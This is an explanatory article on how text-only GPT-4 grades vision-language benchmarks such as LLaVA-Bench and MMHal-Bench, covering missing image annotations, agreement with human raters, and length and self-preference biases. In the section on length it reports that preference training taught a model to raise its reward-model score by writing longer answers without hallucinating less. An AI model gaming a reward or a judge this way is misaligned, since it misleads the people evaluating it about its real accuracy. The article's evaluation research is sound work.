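# Text-only GPT-4 as a judge of vision-language benchmarks: agreement with human raters and dependence on image annotations

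## How a language model grades answers about images it cannot see

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question, and answers in text. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Starting in 2023, several benchmarks used GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI, as the judge that scored the answers. They used an interface that accepted only text, so GPT-4 relied on annotations instead of the image. Annotations are any written information about the image, such as captions, lists of objects with coordinates, or an answer written by a person who could see it. How far the scores can be trusted depends on how closely they match the ratings of people who can see the image, and on how much they change when someone alters the annotations, replaces the judge model or reruns the test.

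### Why the judge worked from text

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 is a safer and more useful ChatGPT that understands images* (2023). The model could process images, but the public could not use that ability. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-4*, image input was still a research preview, and developers could make only text requests through the API (the interface by which other programs call the model). OpenAI released image input more broadly in September, with its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). Developers gained the ability to send images through the API with GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which OpenAI introduced on November 6 in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023).

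For almost eight months, anyone who wanted GPT-4 to grade answers about images in bulk had to describe the images in words first. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) explained the design of MMHal-Bench by this limitation. The benchmark tests for hallucinations, which are statements in an answer that the image does not support.

Human raters can see the images, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Sun and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 human comparisons of image-based answers at $3,000, or about 30 cents each, but each new model or version needs another round of comparisons.

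Older automatic metrics were fast but did not suit open-ended answers. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text, but a good answer to an open question may share few. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Fuxiao Liu, Kevin Lin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the metrics available for images. CIDEr and SPICE, which score a caption by its similarity to human captions, do not penalize hallucination properly. CHAIR looks for objects in a caption that are missing from the image, but it needs complicated hand-written matching rules and gives unstable results. Yes/no tests avoid this matching by asking only questions of a fixed form, such as whether a certain object is in the image. Sun and colleagues found that the results sometimes disagreed with the model's longer descriptions.

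GPT-4 looked like a solution because it already worked as a judge of text. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, it agreed with people on which of two chatbot answers was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But those conversations were entirely text, so GPT-4 had all the information that the human raters had.

### From photograph to score

Haotian Liu, Chunyuan Li and colleagues, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the 2023 paper that introduced the vision-language model LLaVA, used a procedure that later benchmarks varied:

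1. The researchers choose an image and obtain an annotation of it, either from an existing dataset or by writing one.
2. They write a question about the image, or have GPT-4 write one from the annotation.
3. The tested model receives the image and the question, and produces an answer.
4. The researchers assemble a judge prompt from the question, the annotation, the answer and the grading instructions. The LLaVA prompt also contains a second answer, which GPT-4 wrote from the annotation alone, as a standard of comparison.
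5. GPT-4 returns a score and an explanation. For LLaVA the scale runs from 1 to 10 and covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

Let I be the image, t its annotation and q the question. The tested model produces an answer a = M(I, q). A human rater's score is H(I, q, a), whereas the judge's score is J(t, q, a), which depends on the image only through t. If two photographs have the same annotation, the judge has no basis for scoring the same answer differently on the two, even if the answer is true of one and false of the other.

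In some benchmarks, the judge scores one answer at a time, and in others it chooses the better of two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both formats as common practice, along with grading against a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues describe drawbacks of both. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because n models make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten models and 190 for twenty. Single scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

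Comparisons are also subject to position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and in 30% it favored whichever answer came first. To address this, they run each comparison twice and count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders.

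### What annotations leave out

The LLaVA paper prints the annotation of one photograph in full. The photograph comes from COCO, a public collection of labeled images, and has five captions. Slightly shortened, they are:

- people standing by a black vehicle with assorted luggage
- luggage around a vehicle in underground parking
- people trying to fit all their luggage into an SUV
- a sport utility vehicle in a public garage, being packed for a trip
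- people with luggage near a van that is transporting it

The same photograph also has twelve bounding boxes, which are rectangles around objects, each labeled with the object's name. Four numbers give each box's left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the image's width and height.

| Object name | Number of boxes | Coordinates of one of them |
|---|---|---|
| person | 3 | 0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694 |
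| backpack | 2 | 0.755, 0.413, 0.846, 0.692 |
| suitcase | 2 | 0.758, 0.413, 0.845, 0.690 |
| bicycle | 1 | 0.282, 0.363, 0.327, 0.442 |
| car | 4 | 0.261, 0.101, 0.787, 0.626 |

The two kinds of annotation overlap little. Only the captions mention the vehicle's color, the garage and the packing, while the bicycle, which takes up less than half a percent of the picture, and the three other cars appear only in the boxes. The boxes also don't record depth. Two of the three "person" boxes lie wholly inside the largest car box, so each of those people could be in front of the vehicle, behind it or sitting in it.

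Annotations contain mistakes as well as gaps. One caption lists a van where another lists an SUV. The backpack and the suitcase in the table have almost identical coordinates, so they are probably one bag labeled twice. When GPT-4 wrote a description from this text, it counted two backpacks and two suitcases. A judge with the same text would have no reason to object to that count.

Other benchmarks supplied other kinds of text. MMHal-Bench gives its judge two things, one of which is a list of object names without their number, color, position or actions. Region captions are much richer. They are short descriptions of many parts of one image, each with a bounding box. Fuxiao Liu and colleagues used a dataset with typically 21 regions per image, but they still had to drop questions about facial expressions because the captions didn't describe them. They also warn that when regions overlap,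 GPT-4 can take "woman wearing a long dress" and "woman wearing a yellow dress" for two women. In one of their examples, different captions identify what appears to be the same portion of meat as chicken, beef and pork, so the captions would support an answer naming any of the three.

A long description written by hand for the benchmark covers more, but only what its writer could make out. The LLaVA paper's description of an open refrigerator, for example, does not identify one plastic bag, the contents of one container, or the brand or flavor of one yogurt.

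A reference answer is even narrower, since it gives the judge a standard for only one question, but it is very useful where it applies. Zheng and colleagues found that, on ten math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. An open request to describe a picture is harder to grade because no reference answer lists everything a correct description might include.

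### Two errors that missing annotation causes

Suppose the judge has only the five captions of the luggage photograph, and the tested model writes that there is a bicycle on the left. The bicycle is real, but no caption mentions it, so the judge may raise a false alarm by marking it as a hallucination. If the judge instead has only the boxes, and the model wrongly writes that the vehicle is red, the judge may miss the error because the object names and coordinates don't show the vehicle's color.

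The judge's errors depend on how it treats details that are missing from the annotation. If it marks them all as false, it will catch invented details but also reject true ones, whereas if it accepts them, it will let the inventions through. Better instructions can change how often each error occurs, but they cannot eliminate both, because the prompt lacks the information needed to tell true details from invented ones.

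A printed example from GAVIE, the grading method of Fuxiao Liu and colleagues, shows the judge marking down answers that mention an object missing from the image annotations. The instruction told the tested models to notice a red wine glass beside a white food container. Two answers confirmed that the glass was there, and the judge gave each of them 1 out of 10 for accuracy. The explanation for one score was that there was "no mention of one in the image details". The low scores were probably right, because the instruction was written to mislead the models. But by the same reasoning, the judge would have marked down a correct answer about a real wine glass that the annotators had not captioned.

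Sun and colleagues, by contrast, warned their judge that the human-written answer might not cover every object, but their prompt does not apply this consistently. In one of its worked examples, the tested model describes a brown dog on a beach, near the water. Neither the object names nor the human answer mentions the dog's color or any water. The sample analysis in the prompt does not flag "brown" but marks the water as a hallucination, on the ground that there is none in the image. A judge with only the text could not know that.

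When the annotation doesn't help, GPT-4 can rely on what is usually true. Haotian Liu and colleagues report a case from a separate experiment in which text-only GPT-4, given no annotation, had to decide whether a rocking chair was made of wood or silk. It noted that it had no image, but correctly chose wood because silk is an uncommon material for rocking chairs. This kind of reasoning is a weak defense against hallucination. Fuxiao Liu and colleagues suspect that vision-language models hallucinate because they produce words that usually go with the question, whatever the image contains. If so, hallucinations are typically plausible, and a judge that relies on plausibility will tend to miss them.

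How often these errors occur has to be measured. Haotian Liu and colleagues described text-only grading as consistent and accurate in their study, but left its robustness in other situations to future work.

### Measuring agreement with human raters

The simplest measure is item-level agreement, the share of individual answers, or pairs of answers, on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. For pairs, the usual test is whether the judge gives the higher score to the answer that people (or GPT-4) preferred. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies this test to a range of benchmarks. Agreement needs to be compared with a baseline, because if 90 of 100 answers contain a hallucination, a judge that always reports a hallucination reaches 90% without reading any of them.

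Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Take four models with average human scores h of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and average judge scores j of 5, 6, 7 and 10. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(h − h̄)(j − j̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(j − j̄)²],

where h̄ and j̄ are the means, here 5 and 7. This gives 16/√(20 × 14), or about 0.96. It falls short of 1 because the judge's scores do not lie on a straight line against the human ones. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, and since both sides put the four models in the same order, it is exactly 1. If the judge had swapped the two middle models, it would be 0.8. Neither measure registers that the judge was on average two points more generous than the people.

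A correlation over whole models, as in this example, is a system-level correlation. It can be high while item-level agreement is poor, and vice versa. In the invented figures below, each model gives 100 answers, and the human and the judge each flag answers as containing a hallucination.

| Judge's errors | Model | Flagged by human | Flagged by judge | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | A | 20 | 38 | 70 |
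| Spread evenly | B | 40 | 46 | 70 |
| Spread evenly | C | 60 | 54 | 70 |
| Spread unevenly | D | 20 | 26 | 94 |
| Spread unevenly | E | 22 | 22 | 100 |
| Spread unevenly | F | 24 | 20 | 96 |

For models A, B and C, the judge wrongly flags 30% of the clean answers and misses 30% of the bad ones, yet it ranks the models perfectly, and both correlations equal 1. With a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, a model whose true hallucination rate is h has a measured rate of f + (1 − f − m)h, which here is 0.3 + 0.4h. The models stay in the correct order as long as f + m is below 1 and both rates are the same for every model. However, the gap between A and C shrinks from 40 points to 16.

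For models D, E and F, the judge agrees with the human on 290 of 300 answers, nearly 97%, but ranks the models in the reverse order. This happens because the models' scores are close together and the judge's few errors are unevenly distributed. It wrongly flags six of D's answers and fails to flag four bad ones from F.

Missing annotations could easily produce this kind of uneven error. A model that describes the background in detail will mention more true things that no annotator wrote down, so it will trigger more false alarms than a model that keeps to the main subject. Comparing two answers does not remove the problem. If both mention the unannotated bicycle in the garage, the errors may cancel out, but if only one does, the model that mentioned it is at a disadvantage.

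## LLaVA-Bench: answers scored against GPT-4's own answer

Haotian Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-Bench to measure LLaVA. The judge scores the tested model's answer alongside one that GPT-4 wrote from the image's annotation.

### The two sets of images

LLaVA-Bench (COCO) has 30 photographs drawn at random from COCO, each with three questions, for a total of 90. The conversation question asks about something visible, such as the number or position of objects. The detailed description question asks for an account of the whole picture, and the complex reasoning question asks for an inference from it. For the luggage photograph, which the paper uses to illustrate its method, GPT-4 wrote the conversation question "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" and the reasoning question "What challenges do these people face?" The annotations are COCO's captions and bounding boxes.

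LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) has 60 questions about 24 images, including indoor and outdoor scenes, memes, paintings and sketches. Each image has a long description written by hand. The researchers meant this set to be hard. For example, one photograph shows a meal at the ramen restaurant Ichiran, and the model has to name the restaurant. The description includes the name and details such as the chopsticks still in their paper wrapper.

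The three question types count equally in the COCO set but not in the In-the-Wild set. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruction-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports category scores for the In-the-Wild set, which imply that reasoning questions carry about 45% of the weight. The overall score therefore favors models that reason fluently in prose.

### How the relative score works

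The judge gives each answer one overall score based on four criteria. A score of 6 may mean that the answer contains an error or that it is correct but lacks detail, and only the judge's written explanation can show which.

For question i, let sᵢ be the score of the tested model's answer and rᵢ the score of GPT-4's reference answer. The relative score is

R = 100 × Σsᵢ / Σrᵢ.

Here is an invented example with one question of each type:

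| Question | Tested model | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 6 | 8 |
| Detailed description | 5 | 9 |
| Complex reasoning | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 19 | 25 |

The relative score is 100 × 19/25, or 76. If the judge had scored each reference answer one point lower and the model's answers the same, the relative score would have been 100 × 19/22, or about 86, ten points higher.

The scale also does not start at zero. The lowest possible score is 1, so a model that fails every question still gets a relative score of about 11 if the reference answers average 9. LLaVA without its training on image conversations scored 21.5 on the COCO set, close to the bottom of the scale.

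Scores reported on the same questions can look alike without being comparable, because papers use different scales. *Large Multilingual Models Pivot Zero-Shot Multimodal Learning across Languages* (2023) uses the 90 questions and GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10, but rescales the average to a range of 1 to 100. A model with an average of 7 would get roughly 70 on that scale, but its relative score would be 82 if the reference answers averaged 8.5.

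### GPT-4 as author and judge

In both sets, GPT-4 writes the reference answer from the annotation and grades that answer against the same annotation. In the COCO set, it also writes the questions. GPT-4 used the same kind of captions and boxes to produce the 158,000 examples of image conversations that LLaVA was trained on.

When GPT-4 writes a question from the captions and boxes, they usually contain the answer, so the judge seldom lacks the information to check the main point. But the questions then don't cover whatever the annotators left out. A model could be poor at seeing those things without losing points, at least on the conversation questions.

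The reference answer also carries over any mistakes in the annotation. For example, a model that counted the double-labeled bag in the luggage photograph only once would contradict both the annotation and GPT-4's answer, giving the judge two reasons to mark it down. These reasons are not independent, because GPT-4 based its answer on the annotation.

The judge may also prefer its own responses, a tendency that *Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes as self-enhancement bias. On LLaVA-Bench, this would raise the scores of the reference answers and so lower every model's relative score. The ranking would stay the same if all the relative scores fell by the same proportion. But LLaVA was trained on text that GPT-4 wrote, so if the judge prefers that style, LLaVA has an advantage over models trained on other data. The original results don't separate this effect from better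 understanding of the images.

LLaVA scored much higher on the COCO set (85.1) than on the In-the-Wild set (67.3). The COCO questions resemble LLaVA's training data, which would help explain the gap, but the In-the-Wild set is also harder by design.

### Strawberries and yogurt

The photograph of the open refrigerator is from the In-the-Wild set. In its description, a box of strawberries is on the left and a stack of three yogurts is on the right: a large Fage non-fat yogurt, a small Fage blueberry yogurt, and a small cup of unknown brand and flavor.

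When asked whether the refrigerator in an image contained strawberry-flavored yogurt, LLaVA answered yes. Haotian Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the refrigerator contains only yogurt and strawberries. They suggest that LLaVA sometimes perceives an image as a "bag of patches", registering the parts but not how they belong together.

A judge that cannot see the picture can catch this error because the description lists the strawberries separately from the yogurts and names the yogurt flavors its writer could read. Nothing in the description supports LLaVA's "yes." A caption such as "a refrigerator full of fruit and yogurt" would have given the judge no reason to reject that answer.

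But "no" isn't fully supported either, since the third yogurt could be strawberry. The most accurate answer would be that no strawberry yogurt is identifiable and that one cup's flavor is unclear. GPT-4's reference answer, which the developers released with the questions, first states flatly that there is no strawberry-flavored yogurt, then undermines that claim by listing a small cup of unknown flavor. A judge would probably still prefer this answer to LLaVA's. If the person describing the image had been able to read that cup's label and had found the word "strawberry", LLaVA's answer would have been right.

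A more open question about the same refrigerator is what meals the user could cook. LLaVA suggested a fruit salad and a smoothie, and mentioned using the eggs and the juice. The description lists neither eggs nor juice, but it includes a container with unknown contents and an unidentified bag. The judge therefore has to decide whether LLaVA invented the eggs or saw something the description's writer missed. The answer is also long, practical and mostly consistent with the description, so a judge asked for one overall score may well give it a good one.

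### The results and their repeatability

On the COCO set, LLaVA scored 83.1 on conversation, 75.3 on detailed description, 96.5 on complex reasoning and 85.1 overall. On the In-the-Wild set, Haotian Liu and colleagues compared it with two earlier vision-language models. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs, with each model generating new answers in each run.

| Type of question | OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | LLaVA, one set of answers judged three times |
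|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 19.3 ± 0.5 | 54.6 ± 1.4 | 57.3 ± 1.9 | 58.8 ± 0.6 |
| Detailed description | 19.0 ± 0.5 | 29.1 ± 1.2 | 52.5 ± 6.3 | 49.2 ± 0.8 |
| Complex reasoning | 19.1 ± 0.7 | 32.9 ± 0.7 | 81.7 ± 1.8 | 81.4 ± 0.3 |
| All | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 38.1 ± 1.0 | 67.3 ± 2.0 | 66.7 ± 0.3 |

For the last column, the researchers had GPT-4 grade one set of LLaVA's answers three times. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 2.0 across full runs. Variances add, unlike standard deviations, so the two figures should be squared before comparing them. On these figures, the judge's inconsistency accounts for only about 2% of the variation between full runs (0.09 out of 4). Nearly all of the variation came from LLaVA answering differently each time, especially when it had to write a detailed description. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of a standard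 deviation, but the difference here is large.

This is good evidence that the same version of GPT-4, given the same prompt and annotations, will grade the same answers nearly the same way. It doesn't show that the grades are right, since the judge can mistake an unannotated object for a hallucination in all three gradings. The test also used only one version of GPT-4, so it doesn't show how a different version would grade the answers.

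The ± figures also don't include the error from the choice of questions. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, and the reference answers average 8. With 60 questions, the standard error of the model's average is 2/√60, or about 0.26 points, which is roughly 3 points of relative score. That is larger than the variation between LLaVA's runs. The real error is probably larger, because several questions share each image. Comparing two models on the same questions removes part of this error.

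Many published differences are about this size. Lu and colleagues, whose team overlapped with LLaVA's, tested larger versions of the model on the In-the-Wild set. The version with 33 billion parameters scored 73.9 and the 65-billion version 74.2, while Google's chatbot Bard scored 77.8 and Microsoft's Bing Chat 71.5. Changing how the 13-billion version searched for the most probable wording raised its score from 70.1 to 73.5, nearly as much as moving to the 33-billion version. Lu and colleagues warn that the set is small and that their comparison may not be statistically significant. This warning applies to the order of Bard, Bing Chat and the larger LLaVA models, but not to a gap as large as the one between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

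### An upper bound that a model exceeded

Haotian Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4's reference answers as an "approximate theoretical upper bound" because GPT-4 is given a correct written description of the image, whereas the tested model has to work out what the image shows from its pixels. A score of 100 would then mean that the tested model's answers were rated as highly as GPT-4's despite this disadvantage.

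Within months, a model had passed that mark on one type of question. Sun and colleagues tested LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA with further training on human preferences, on what was apparently the COCO set:

| Model | Conversation | Detailed description | Complex reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 75.1 | 75.4 | 92.3 | 81.0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7 billion | 93.0 | 79.0 | 109.5 | 94.1 |
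| LLaVA, 13 billion | 87.2 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 84.9 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13 billion | 93.9 | 82.5 | 110.1 | 95.6 |

R exceeds 100 whenever the judge gives the model's answers more points in total than the reference answers. Since no answer can score above 10, a relative score of 110.1 on the reasoning questions means that GPT-4 gave its own reference answers an average of at most 10/1.101, or about 9.1.

It makes sense that the bound failed on reasoning first. To discuss the challenges facing people with a pile of luggage and one car, a model needs to recognize little more than the luggage and the car. The full annotation then gives GPT-4 only a small advantage, and the higher score goes to the answer the judge rates as more helpful. On detailed description, where the annotation matters more, LLaVA-RLHF stayed well below 100.

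A vision-language model could also outscore the reference by correctly describing image details that the annotators left out. But the judge can't distinguish these details from plausible inventions, so a score above 100 doesn't prove better visual perception.

Sometimes the reference answer is weak. One In-the-Wild question asks for a detailed recipe for a lobster dish, and GPT-4's answer lists the main ingredients with a statement that it cannot provide a full recipe. Any model that writes a sensible recipe has a fair chance of outscoring this answer, even if it interprets the image poorly. The reference answers are a reasonable baseline, but a relative score of 94 does not mean that a model understands images 94% as well as someone with a correct description of them.

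### The reward for length and detail

The judge's instructions include level of detail, so the fuller of two equally accurate answers should score higher. The original results give some hint of how much detail outweighs accuracy. LLaVA led BLIP-2 by only 2.7 points on conversation questions, which ask about visible facts, but by 48.8 on complex reasoning. BLIP-2 tends to answer in a phrase. Asked what was unusual about a photograph of a man ironing on the back of a taxi, it replied that a man was sitting on the back of a yellow cab. LLaVA wrote a paragraph that identified the ironing. But when asked to describe the scene, it also said the man was holding a portable ladder, which appears in neither the reference description nor GPT-4's answer about the image in OpenAI's demonstration.

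LLaVA was the more useful model in that exchange. But most of its 29-point lead on the benchmark came from questions that call for long prose answers, so the gap is not entirely due to a difference in how well the models perceive images.

Lu and colleagues found something similar when they added text-only conversations to the training data. Scores on the In-the-Wild set rose by about 2 points for both the 33-billion and the 65-billion model. Scores on another benchmark, MM-Vet, rose by about 1 point, so the training may have improved how the models use images. It may also have taught them to write in a way that GPT-4 scores more highly.

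The clearest warning comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model and ran each on LLaVA-Bench, MMHal-Bench, POPE and MMBench. MMHal-Bench tests for hallucination, POPE asks yes/no questions about which objects are in an image, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMBench | MMHal-Bench |
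|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 81.0 | 76.0 | 38.7 | 1.3 |
| Plus yes/no questions | 30.4 | 82.0 | 42.9 | 2.0 |
| Plus yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions | 86.3 | 82.7 | 52.1 | 1.8 |
| The same, then preference training | 93.4 | 82.7 | 48.9 | 1.8 |
| The same, with extra facts for the reward model | 94.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 | 2.1 |

Adding yes/no questions improved the model on the three other benchmarks but cut its LLaVA-Bench score by more than half. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to give very short answers. This can't fully explain the results, because the score recovered completely when the model was trained on all three extra datasets, and adding only the captions also lowered the score, to 46.6. Still, a 50-point drop in a model that had become better at recognizing objects shows how far LLaVA-Bench scores can diverge from visual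 accuracy.

Preference training had the opposite effect, raising the LLaVA-Bench score by 7.1 points while POPE and MMHal-Bench stayed the same and MMBench fell. Sun and colleagues attribute this to longer answers. The model had learned to score higher with the reward model (which predicts human preferences during training) by writing more, without hallucinating less. They note that automated judges may also favor longer answers, and that the extra text tends to bring extra hallucinations in vision-language models. When they gave the reward model additional facts about the images, MMHal-Bench improved from 1.8 to 2.1, but LLaVA-Bench rose by only 0.7 points, far less than it had risen with the training that did not reduce hallucination.

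Lee and colleagues, however, found no general preference for longer answers when they plotted answer length against scores from GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can see images. They think this is because their judge graded one answer at a time against a detailed rubric. LLaVA-Bench shows its judge two answers together and lists detail among the criteria, so their finding is weak evidence that its judge has no such preference.

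### Agreement with human raters

*Visual Instruction Tuning* reports no comparison between GPT-4's scores and those of human raters on either set. It describes the grading as consistent and accurate, but the repeated gradings support only the claim of consistency. Sun and colleagues later chose LLaVA-Bench partly for its "high alignment with human preferences", but the agreement figure they give is for MMHal-Bench.

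Lee and colleagues did collect human scores. They drew 15 questions at random from LLaVA-Bench and wrote a separate scoring rubric for each. Nine undergraduates rated answers from three vision-language models (Fuyu, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V) on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with the scores of several judge models. Prometheus-Vision, a judge the team had trained that can see the images, matched the human scores most closely on these questions.

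| Judge | Sees the image | Pearson correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0.061 |
| GPT-4 | No | 0.389 |
| GPT-4V | Yes | 0.452 |
| Prometheus-Vision (13 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.639 |

Text-only GPT-4's correlation of 0.389 on the LLaVA-Bench questions is weak. On 15 questions from each of two other benchmarks, it reached 0.715 and 0.818. Its inability to see the images can't be the only problem, because GPT-4V, which can see them, did little better on the LLaVA-Bench questions.

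The sample is too small for a firm conclusion. If each question contributed one pair of scores, the 95% confidence interval around 0.389 runs from about −0.15 to 0.75. The interval for Prometheus-Vision runs from about 0.19 to 0.87, so even the ranking of the judges is uncertain.

The study also gave GPT-4 a caption generated by LLaVA-1.5 in place of the benchmark's hand-written description, along with a reference answer from GPT-4V and the rubric. The caption was probably worse than the original description, and since LLaVA-1.5 had also written some of the answers, the caption could repeat an answer's mistakes and appear to confirm them. This could lower agreement with people, but the other additions could raise it, because GPT-4V had seen the image and the rubric specified what to look for. The correlation of 0.389 is therefore not an estimate of how well the original procedure agrees with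 people. It was also calculated over single answers, so it doesn't show whether LLaVA-Bench ranks whole models in the order that people would.

Lee and colleagues ran a second test on a larger set of human judgments, the preferences Sun and colleagues had collected to train LLaVA-RLHF. The raters chose between two answers to questions from LLaVA's training data and were told to put avoiding hallucination first. GPT-4 had written these questions in the same way as those in the COCO set. Text-only GPT-4 scored the answer people preferred higher in 64% of cases, compared with 73% for GPT-4V and 50% for guessing.

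The two judge models agreed with each other much better than either agreed with people. Across all 60 In-the-Wild questions, text-only GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.712 with GPT-4V's, not far below the 0.769 correlation between GPT-4V's own repeated scores. Agreement between two versions of GPT-4 is therefore a poor substitute for human ratings.

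## MMHal-Bench: object names and a human-written answer

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to test for hallucination directly, whereas a LLaVA-Bench score mixes accuracy with detail and helpfulness. They had a person write the reference answers, so GPT-4 no longer grades against answers it wrote itself.

### Questions that an early LLaVA model got wrong

The benchmark has 96 questions, each with its own image. Eight types of question cross with twelve topics, such as animals, food, furniture and vehicles. The images come from the validation and test sets of OpenImages, a public collection of labeled photographs. Because the questions are new, a tested model is unlikely to have met them in training. Sun and colleagues print one example of each type, shortened here:

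| Type | Question | Human-written answer | LLaVA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object attribute | What color is the fire hydrant cap? | Yellow | Red |
| Adversarial object | Is the jam on the bread made of strawberry? | There is no jam | Yes |
| Comparison | Which electronic device is larger? | The iPod touch is larger than the iPod nano | The iPod is larger than the cell phone |
| Counting | How many oysters can you see? | Five | Three |
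| Spatial relation | Where is the yellow boat relative to the white yacht? | In front of it | Behind it |
| Environment | Indoors or outdoors? | Indoors, in an ice stadium | Outdoors, on a frozen lake |
| Holistic description | Describe the image in detail | A book, a pen and a television on a table; the screen shows a man speaking in a park | A man with a suit and a mustache sits in front of a television |
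| Other | What is the name of the book? | "Proverbial Philosophy" | "The Over-Soul" |

MMHal-Bench uses questions designed and filtered to make the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA hallucinate. Other models also hallucinated on them, but the selection makes comparisons with that version unfair. The 13-billion version averaged 1.11 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the 7-billion version averaged 1.55, even though the larger model did better on LLaVA-Bench. Almost any retraining would probably raise the larger model's score, because the questions target the mistakes of that particular version.

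### What the judge reads

The prompt opens with a definition of hallucination that covers false claims about objects, actions, emotions and any other detail the image doesn't support. Five worked examples follow, each with an analysis and a yes/no verdict. The grading instructions precede the four items for the case being graded: the names of object categories in the image, the question, the human-written answer and the tested model's answer. The judge doesn't receive the image or any bounding boxes.

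The object names come from the OpenImages labels and carry little information. The list is "Tree, Tower" for a photograph of a smokestack giving off smoke, and "Lynx, Cat" for a picture of two cats. The judge can get the information that the tower is a smokestack, or that there are two cats, only from the human-written answer. If the question asks for a single fact, such as the color of a hydrant's cap, that answer is usually enough to grade the response.

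The worked examples are less clear about answers that go beyond the annotation. In the smokestack example, the tested model lists pollutants and their health effects, and the sample analysis counts this in its favor because it follows from the smoke. In another, the model describes a large black and white panda on a branch in its natural habitat. The sample verdict is "no hallucination", although the annotation mentions only a panda on a branch against a blurry background, which would fit a zoo just as well. In the earlier example of the dog on the beach, however, the sample analysis rejects the water, which the annotation doesn't mention.

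The judge writes a short explanation and then picks one of seven ratings:

| Informativeness of the answer | With hallucination | Without hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Not informative | 0 | 3 |
| Somewhat informative | 1 | 4 |
| Very informative | 2 | 5 |
| Very informative, with good analysis or reasoning | – | 6 |

Any rating below 3 therefore means that the judge found a hallucination. If k is the level of informativeness, from 0 to 3, a rating equals k for an answer with a hallucination and k + 3 for one without. Averaged over all the questions, this gives

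average rating = average k + 3(1 − h),

where h is the hallucination rate, the share of ratings below 3. A model can thus raise its average by hallucinating less, or by giving more informative answers while hallucinating just as often.

Researchers still use this prompt, but with newer judges, because the original judge, gpt-4-0314, is deprecated (*SHIELD*, 2025). *CHASD* (2026), for example, reprints the prompt for use with GPT-4o.

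### Agreement with people in 94% of cases

Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human ones on answers from LLaVA-13B and IDEFICS-80B, an open vision-language model with 80 billion parameters. GPT-4's judgment of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched the human judgment in 94% of cases.

The paper reports only the percentage, 94%. If people checked all 96 answers from both models, that figure covers 192 verdicts, with 11 or 12 disagreements. The standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06/192), or about 1.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 91% to 97%. The interval would be somewhat wider if the judge tends to err on the same questions for both models.

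This agreement is well above what a judge would achieve by reporting a hallucination every time, so the text was usually enough for GPT-4 to judge these two models. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84% of LLaVA's answers and 61% of IDEFICS's, or about 140 of the 192. It disagreed with people on at most 12 answers, so people must have found hallucinations in 128 to 152. A judge that always reported a hallucination would therefore have agreed with people in 67% to 79% of cases.

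The figure is less reassuring about answers without hallucinations, because GPT-4 judged only about 52 answers to be free of them. If all 12 disagreements were hallucinations that it missed, then 23% of those 52 answers contained one. If they were all false alarms, it wrongly flagged 12 of 64 answers without hallucinations, or 19%. False alarms matter more as models improve. For a model that hallucinates in 30% of its answers, a false-alarm rate of 19% would add 13 percentage points to the measured rate.

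The comparison also covers only the yes/no verdict, so it doesn't show whether people would have given the same ratings from 0 to 6. Two models are also too few to show whether the judge ranks models as people would. One of the two is the model whose mistakes guided the choice of questions. Most of its printed answers are single sentences that directly contradict the human-written answer, such as giving three oysters instead of five. These errors should be the easiest to catch with a text-only judge.

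### Human raters in place of GPT-4

Within months, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) judged GPT-4 much less favorably in *RLHF-V*, finding that it "cannot reliably detect hallucinations" because MMHal-Bench's annotations are incomplete. They were using the benchmark to test a vision-language model, also named RLHF-V, that they had trained on human corrections of hallucinated passages. They kept GPT-4's informativeness score but had people decide which answers contained hallucinations.

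Yu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 was wrong. Three of the models they tested, however, also appear in the original results:

| Model | Hallucination rate according to GPT-4 (Sun and colleagues) | Hallucination rate according to people (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 76% (7 billion parameters), 84% (13 billion) | 70.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 58% (both sizes) | 64.4% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 57% (13 billion) | 65.6% |

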